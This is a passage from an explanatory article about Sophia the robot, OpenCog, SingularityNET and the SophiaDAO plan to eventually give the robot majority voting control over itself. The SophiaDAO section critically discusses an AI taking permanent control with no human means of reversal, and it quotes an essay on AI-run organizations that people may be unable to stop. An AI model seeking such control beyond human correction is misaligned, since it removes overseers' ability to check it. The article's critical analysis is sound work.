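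This may mean only that more was going on in the software during conversation. The researchers called their findings preliminary and noted that there are at least 420 ways to calculate Phi. Some of them thought Phi captured just one of many properties of consciousness. Hanson Robotics was less careful on its website, which said that its software "generates the Tononi Phi signals of consciousness".

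### The argument over Sophia's public image

Critics had been complaining about claims like this since Sophia became famous. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, responded on Twitter to a Business Insider interview with the robot. He wrote that it was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic" and suggested calling it "Potemkin AI". In a later Facebook post, which The Daily Dot quoted, he said that many people were "being deceived" into thinking Sophia was intelligent: "It has no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says."

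Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, was more worried about how such a robot might affect people's standing. She told The Verge that Saudi Arabia's decision to grant Sophia citizenship was "obviously bullshit," and Quartz repeated her explanation: "It's about having a supposed equal you can turn on and off."

A year later, the organizers of a conference in Mauritius invited Bryson to speak and then advertised Sophia as if the robot were a person. Bryson published her reply in *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically* (2018), saying she could not support "this kind of fraud". She offered to come if the organizers told the audience who had written the robot's speech and put one of its programmers on the panel to answer questions. She could not travel, but she heard afterwards that the organizers had made clear the speech was completely scripted. Unlike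 LeCun, she thought "puppet" was becoming a worse description as AI improved. She wanted people to know who was responsible for the robot's words, however clever the software was.

Hanson himself had added to the confusion. The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) reported that he had told the talk show host Jimmy Kimmel that Sophia was "basically alive", a claim it called grossly misleading. Goertzel replied that Hanson was an artist who spoke from the heart and saw himself as bringing his sculptures to life.

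Goertzel readily admitted that Sophia did not have AGI, and he told The Verge it was "not ideal" that some people thought otherwise. But he preferred this mistake to the belief that AGI would never come, and he said worldwide publicity had obvious benefits for a startup. His admission about publicity weakens his defense, because the company was gaining from a misunderstanding that it could have done more to correct.

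Goertzel was also open about how the software worked, and described the three control systems in an article for the online magazine *H+*. On Fridman's podcast he admitted that Sophia would probably have annoyed him too if he had not known Hanson. He then attacked LeCun for working at Facebook, which he said used AI to push people towards "vapid consumerism and political extremism", but even if true, this does not answer LeCun's complaint about Sophia.

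Goertzel had a better argument, based on Hanson's remark that people want the illusion. He said that audiences credit Sophia with too much understanding even after someone explains the software on stage. But his main example, the Dick robot in Austin, is a poor test of openness, because the team told people about the human operator only after they had enjoyed the conversation. Some people may believe in the robot whatever they hear, but others may not, and they need the explanation to make up their minds. The Mauritius conference showed that organizers could provide an explanation and still have Sophia on stage.

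### Hanson's move to other software

By 2020 Hanson's team described Sophia's dialogue software as an "ensemble" of neural networks and symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules. In *Open Arms*, Hanson, Morales and colleagues (2022) listed OpenCog among several existing frameworks that lacked the full set of capabilities they needed for a humanlike robot. This was only partly a criticism of OpenCog's intelligence, because the missing features included an expressive face and cheap, mass-produced arms and hands, which software could not supply. But the team also said it now had its own dialogue system, in which a rules-based controller directed several models.

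According to a notice on the original OpenCog's main code repository, developers had moved the most useful parts elsewhere by 2021, and some of what remains will not run. The same page describes the code as "very far from" AGI, and OpenPsi as a mixture of two unrelated ideas that somebody still needs to separate. Goertzel later rebuilt the framework as Hyperon.

Sentience Quest, a design that Hanson and colleagues published in 2025, uses large language models for much of what Goertzel had hoped OpenCog would do. A fast "reflex layer" uses a rules engine for physical reflexes and basic emotional reactions. A slower layer uses language models to interpret events, manage goals and update the robot's simulated emotions. One database stores the robot's goals, experiences and picture of itself and the world. Another stores the relationships between them, such as which event caused which.

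A component called the Story Weaver combines all this into a running account of the robot's life. It also has a language model write diary entries, which the robot can retrieve later. If someone asked this version of Sophia about an earlier meeting, it could in principle answer from its own records instead of a script.

Parts of the design resemble OpenCog. Its "drivers" turn needs into goals, much as OpenPsi's urges did, and it also stores knowledge as a network. But it has no counterpart to Probabilistic Logic Networks, so it depends on language models for most of its reasoning.

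Hanson and his coauthors call their early results promising and say that the robot can generate its own goals and refer to its own experiences. They describe the kinds of test they use but give no scores or comparisons with other systems. They concede that it is hard to tell truly emergent behavior from programmed behavior. Their abstract lists measurements of Phi among the early results, but for these they cite the study by Iklé and colleagues, which measured OpenCog.

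## SingularityNET and the plan for public control of Sophia

SingularityNET grew out of Hanson and Goertzel's idea of a "robotic mind-cloud", an online pool of intelligence that many humanoid robots could draw on. In May 2017 Simone Giacomelli visited Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong and ended up working with Goertzel on how to build it with blockchain technology. *The DAO of Sophia*, by Hanson, Goertzel and Lake, traces the first clear version of SingularityNET to that visit.

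Sophia promoted the project at conferences in the autumn of 2017. At Web Summit, Goertzel presented it on stage with Sophia and a robot that looked like Einstein. He said that everything a robot learned would go into the "AI mind cloud", where other robots and even phone apps could use it, as Ingham (2017) reported in *Bringing AI Development to the Masses*. The founders planned to raise money by selling tokens, the network's own digital currency, and they had Sophia help announce the sale, according to Futurism's *The World's First Robot Citizen Needs Your Help to Become Smarter*. Goertzel said in Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences* that he wanted "a war chest" because he expected to compete with Google and Facebook.

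### How the marketplace was meant to work

Suppose a robot in a care home hears a resident speak Korean and has no software for that language. It sends the recording to a translation program on the network and offers ten tokens for an English version. The translation program handles only text, so it pays a speech recognition program four tokens to transcribe the recording. It translates the transcript, returns the English to the robot and keeps the remaining six tokens. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, handle the payments. Nobody has to arrange the deal between the two programs, whose developers may never have heard of each other.

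Goertzel hoped that general intelligence would emerge from many exchanges like this. He told Ingham that a program that plays Go could consult one that specializes in geometry, and a driverless car could look up an obstacle it did not recognize. But he told Bitcoin Magazine that the network would not remove the need for basic research on reasoning, learning and memory. This concession is important because a program has to identify what information or skill it lacks before it can hire another program to help, and a marketplace cannot give it that ability.

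The founders built the network mainly out of a political belief that everyone should share the benefits of AI and that a few powerful institutions should not dominate them. Anyone who could write an AI program would be able to offer it without working for a large company or a government. The network would eventually become a democratically governed cooperative, according to the documentation of NuNet, a related computing project. An open market makes it easier to take part but does not ensure that the gains are shared. If one company owned the best translation program, most of the money spent on translation would still go to that company.

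There is no clear record that Sophia's mind ever ran on the network. In 2017 the founders planned to install SingularityNET software in robots like Sophia. In its second white paper, SingularityNET (2019) listed Ghost, the OpenCog dialogue engine, among services still under development, along with software for recognizing faces, voices and gestures. SingularityNET also planned for Sophia to build a model, over repeated sessions, of the thoughts and feelings of the person it was talking to.

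### The DAO of Sophia

Hanson and Goertzel's fullest joint statement of their aims is "The DAO of Sophia", an essay they wrote with David Lake. Hanson Robotics' blog index dates it to March 21, 2021. The essay proposes a new nonprofit, SophiaDAO, through which the public would help to raise the robot and eventually set it free. BNB Chain's app directory, in its entry *SophiaVerse*, lists Lake as the founder of a later Sophia project.

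*Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, defines such an organization, or DAO, as a system that lets people govern themselves through rules that run automatically on a public blockchain, without a central authority. Members usually vote with tokens. If they approve a proposal to spend money, the program can release the money without a manager's signature.

The paper compares SophiaDAO to a child's legal guardian. Hanson Robotics, the parent, would pass much of its responsibility for Sophia's care and education to people around the world. SophiaDAO would guide the robot's character, values and research, decide how others could use it, lobby for its protection, and accept responsibility for any harm it caused. All the organization's actions would have to be consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the paper extends to the creativity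 and free expression of "all sentient beings". SophiaDAO would also favor open-source technology.

As guardian, SophiaDAO would also oversee Sophia's commercial use and might sell art. A guardian who earns money from a child's work has a conflict of interest, and the paper does not explain how to deal with it.

They planned to hand over control in three phases:

- In the first, SophiaDAO would be a conventional nonprofit foundation with a DAO inside it. Members would have significant influence but not full control. The authors chose this form because most legal systems had no way for a pure DAO to sign contracts or defend itself in court.
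- In the second, a democratic vote of the human members would control the organization.
- In the third, Sophia would hold most of the voting tokens and control "her own mind and body". The humans would become advisers.

Members would belong to one of three groups, called Schools. Imran (2021), who was helping to set up the organization, describes the Guardians as a small, trusted group who would act as Sophia's legal guardians. The Academy would consist of authorized developers and teachers. The Friends of Sophia would be open to anyone, and its members could also make their own versions of the robot's software.

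### Who would have the votes

In the first phase, each School would have a third of the votes, so the public could never win alone. If the Guardians and the Academy agreed, they would win even if every Friend opposed them, however many Friends there were.

The Friends could win with help from the other Schools, but Imran does not specify how the votes within a School would count. If each School voted as a block, the Friends would need to win over one of the other two. If members' votes counted separately, a unanimous Friends School would have a third of the total and would need slightly more than a quarter of the other two Schools' combined votes for a majority.

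Limiting the Friends is sensible because anyone could join, and a group of strangers could otherwise take over the robot for a joke or for profit. The Schools were the plan's main safeguard against such "governance hacks" in the first phase. But the arrangement gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the Guardians and authorizes the developers, and the plan does not say who that would be.

Voting among the Friends would also be unequal. Imran says each person's votes would depend roughly on how many tokens they held. Every member would get some, and people could earn more through intellectual, social or practical contributions. If one Friend had 60 tokens and 40 others had one each, the 40 could all vote the same way and still lose, 60 to 40. Rewarding people who do the work is reasonable, but if members could buy and sell tokens, a rich person could buy control. The rules on tokens had not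 yet been settled.

For the second phase, Imran suggests giving more weight to members with better reputations. Under the plan, an AI system would track these reputations as a safeguard against people with bad aims once the Schools no longer divided the vote. This could limit the power of money. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a good reputation, and the votes of members who disagreed with the majority might count for less.

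### Whether a DAO removes the conflict between managers and members

The authors claim that a DAO "fundamentally solves the principal-agent dilemma", which arises when one person, the agent, makes decisions on behalf of another, the principal. A company's managers, for example, may pay themselves too much because shareholders cannot watch everything they do. The authors think a DAO can set up its incentives so that no manager or small group can take unfair advantage.

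A DAO can solve part of this problem. If its money is on a blockchain and the program releases it only after a vote, a dishonest director cannot secretly spend it. But most decisions about Sophia would be hard to put into a program. A smart contract can pay a developer to make the robot's conversation kinder, but it cannot assess the quality of the work. Members would have to rely on experts, developers and, in the first phase, the directors of an ordinary foundation. These people would still know more than the members and could act in their own interest.

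The code can also fail. An investment fund called The DAO raised $150 million in May 2016, and a hacker drained $50 million of it within weeks, according to Wikipedia's *Decentralized autonomous organization*. The theft was later reversed, which helped the investors but showed that people could still override the code.

Imran was more cautious than Hanson, Goertzel and Lake. She wrote that fully decentralized organizations were not yet possible and that such networks still needed central help, for example from their founders. She expected good incentives and voting rules to take years to design.

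### Handing control to Sophia

The third phase would begin when SophiaDAO decided that the robot had reached a cognitive and emotional level "generally comparable to an adult human". The organization would then release a reserve of tokens to Sophia, giving the robot a majority of unspecified size. With 51 percent, it would win any simple majority vote even if every human voted against it. SophiaDAO would also receive full rights to Sophia's intellectual property, so in effect the robot would own itself. This implies that Hanson Robotics could keep at least some of those rights until then, even while the public was voting on how to raise the robot.

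If Sophia really became a person, there would be a strong moral case for freeing it, because treating a conscious adult as property would be wrong, however kind its owners were. But it would be hard to know when that point had come. SophiaDAO would design and run the tests, appoint the scientific experts and judge the result. Its members would have reasons to err in either direction, because they would lose their power if the robot passed but gain enormous publicity for a project they had spent years supporting. This problem doesn't arise with a child, because the law sets the age of adulthood and a court can remove a bad guardian.

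The tests would be hard to design. Scientists have no agreed measure of consciousness, and a robot connected to a good language model might give mature answers about grief or responsibility without feeling anything. Adult-level intelligence would not show that Sophia was kind, either. Imran mentions "wisdom" as a condition, but neither she nor the authors explain how to measure it.

The plan includes no way to take control back. Once Sophia had a majority, the humans would need its consent to change the rules. They might still be able to cut off its power or close its servers, but only by acting outside the organization they had created. *AI DAOs Part I II*, an essay by a former AI researcher, says AI-run DAOs are distinctive partly because they can acquire resources and people may not be able to stop them once they start. A simple improvement would be to hand over control gradually and let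 an outside court reverse the decision within a fixed period.

The plan's safeguards mostly protect Sophia from bad people. The tests are the only real protection for people if Sophia turns out badly. The plan fits poorly with Goertzel's views in 2026, when he wanted people to share control of an AGI and to prevent anyone from breaking off a private copy. SophiaDAO would have given one machine a permanent majority, and it invited the public to make private versions of the software.

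### What became of SophiaDAO

There is no clear evidence that SophiaDAO ever took legal form or held a vote. In March 2021 it was described as "incipient", and the legal work was said to be under way. That month, Lim's *The SophiaDAO Vision* invited people to join an open community called the Sophia Collective. Hanson Robotics (2025) reposted her statement on its blog in September 2025, but an old invitation does not show that the organization exists.

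Parts of the plan moved into SophiaVerse, an online game and virtual world that Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET developed together. According to Alchemy's *SophiaVerse*, players customize AI companions and give lessons that are supposed to help train a real AI system connected with Sophia. *SOPHIAVERSE*, a user's online summary of the 2022 plan, includes the three Schools and the final transfer of power. In this version, only selected people and the best players could get the humans' voting tokens, and the organization would destroy those tokens when Sophia took over, so humans would not have even an advisory vote.

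SingularityNET (2023) announced a new SophiaVerse white paper in May 2023. The project later opened a virtual headquarters in Decentraland, an online world where users own the land, and its SOPH token went on sale on several exchanges, according to *Verse Digital launches Sophia the Robot's 'SophiaVerse' HQ in Decentraland*, an announcement by a partner agency. It is unclear how many people play SophiaVerse, or whether their lessons ever changed the physical robot's behavior.

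SingularityNET was also slow to decentralize itself. In spring 2023, almost six years after Giacomelli's visit, it was still "moving toward" a DAO for its own community and asking members how they wanted to elect a supervisory council.

### Grace and Awakening Health

The partners made more progress with a robot for healthcare. Hanson Robotics and Singularity Studio, a SingularityNET spinoff, set up Awakening Health as a joint venture to build Grace, a humanoid robot for hospitals and elder care. In 2021, Grace's developers were combining OpenCog with neural networks and designing the software to run on SingularityNET.

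Grace spoke English and Korean, took patients' temperatures with a thermal camera and mirrored their emotions. In *Cardano enters the age of AI as it welcomes Grace*, Input Output Group announced a plan to move the robot's AI to Cardano, the blockchain it develops, partly to meet American and European rules on personal data. Goertzel expected Grace to absorb human values as it learned from people, and he had the same hope for early AGIs in caring jobs.

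He showed Grace at a United Nations summit in Geneva in July 2023 and asked the robot to advise a nurse in a difficult situation. It replied that patients have the right to choose their own treatment if they understand the consequences. Timoshenko reports in *Unleashing the power of connection* that Goertzel then told the audience that Grace was "not a moral agent like a human is". The answer was good medical ethics, but one reply on stage cannot show whether the robot had learned any values from patients. It is unclear whether any hospital used Grace regularly or whether Awakening Health is still active.

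### SingularityNET's alliances and Hyperon

In March 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. They agreed to merge their tokens into one, though holders could choose whether to convert. CUDOS, which provides computing power, joined that September. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, saying it wanted independent funding and control of its own token, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

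Ocean later gave a more hostile account, saying Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens held by a separate body, oceanDAO. It also said the alliance was governed slowly and with more attention to show than to products. Forkast reported in 2026 that Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this. The partners were arguing over who could decide what happened to a DAO's money, a kind of dispute that DAOs are supposed to prevent.

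The remaining members are SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance released an early test version of OpenCog Hyperon. Developers can use it to combine neural networks, logical reasoning and programs that improve by a process like evolution around a shared store of knowledge. They write for it in a new language called MeTTa. Goertzel said the knowledge store and the language were now very fast but the framework still needed work. The alliance also opened a test version of ASI:Chain, a blockchain designed for billions of AI agents. The alliance was therefore still testing important parts of the network eight years after Goertzel presented the idea with Sophia.

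In 2026 SingularityNET was also building OmegaClaw, a framework for AI agents that uses parts of Hyperon. Goertzel's *DeAI After Mythos* describes it as similar to the agent program OpenClaw, but with better security, reasoning and memory. His *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* describes a discussion with colleagues about having groups of these agents improve themselves in small steps, with people measuring and guiding the changes.

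### Mind Children and Codey

Goertzel's current robot project is Mind Children, a company he founded with Chris Kudla in 2023. He found Kudla while looking for local engineers to help maintain Desdemona, a Hanson robot that sang in his band and that he kept at home on Vashon Island, near Seattle. The company's first robot, Codey, is a three-foot humanoid on wheels, with an expressive face and a planned price of under $10,000, according to GeekWire's *This 3-foot-tall robot wants to be your kid's classroom buddy* (2026). Goertzel wants it to help teachers, keep patients company and remind older people to take their medicine.

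In December 2025, SingularityNET promoted Mind Children's robots as "powered by SingularityNET", in a post reproduced in Coindar's *SingularityNET Partners With MindChildren AI* (2025). Malayil (2026), in *Child-friendly Codey humanoid robot showcases embodied AGI future in education, healthcare*, also says Hyperon is at the core of the company's robots. But GeekWire found that Codey was running on OpenAI's models, with Mind Children's own restrictions added. For now, the robot's conversation therefore depends on one of the few powerful companies whose control of AI the project was meant to prevent. OmegaClaw was due to give Codey long-term memory in the autumn of 2026, but it is unclear whether it has.

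The memory would let Codey recognize people and build on earlier conversations, much as SingularityNET had planned for Sophia in 2019. Mind Children says it will encrypt the data with keys that belong to the user. This is safer than the 2017 mind cloud, which was supposed to make everything a robot learned available to other robots. Codey might still be able to share general skills without sharing what a child told it.

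Codey is still far from being able to do the jobs Goertzel has in mind. Kudla told USA Today in June 2026 that the robot could reliably recognize emotions only when people exaggerated them. It kept interrupting him during the interview and could not yet fetch things. The company had raised a little over $600,000 of the $1 million it wanted from crowdfunding, and planned trials in Korean schools and in American hotels, museums and galleries.

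Researchers who study care robots have doubts about the idea itself. Clara Berridge of the University of Washington surveyed 825 older adults about a talking artificial companion, and few thought it would definitely make them less lonely. Their most common worry was that it would monitor them too much. Julie Carpenter, who studies people's attachments to robots, told GeekWire that the important question was "who the robots are serving". Mind Children plans to make money by selling robots and software subscriptions, and Goertzel has promised that Codey will not advertise to the people it looks after.
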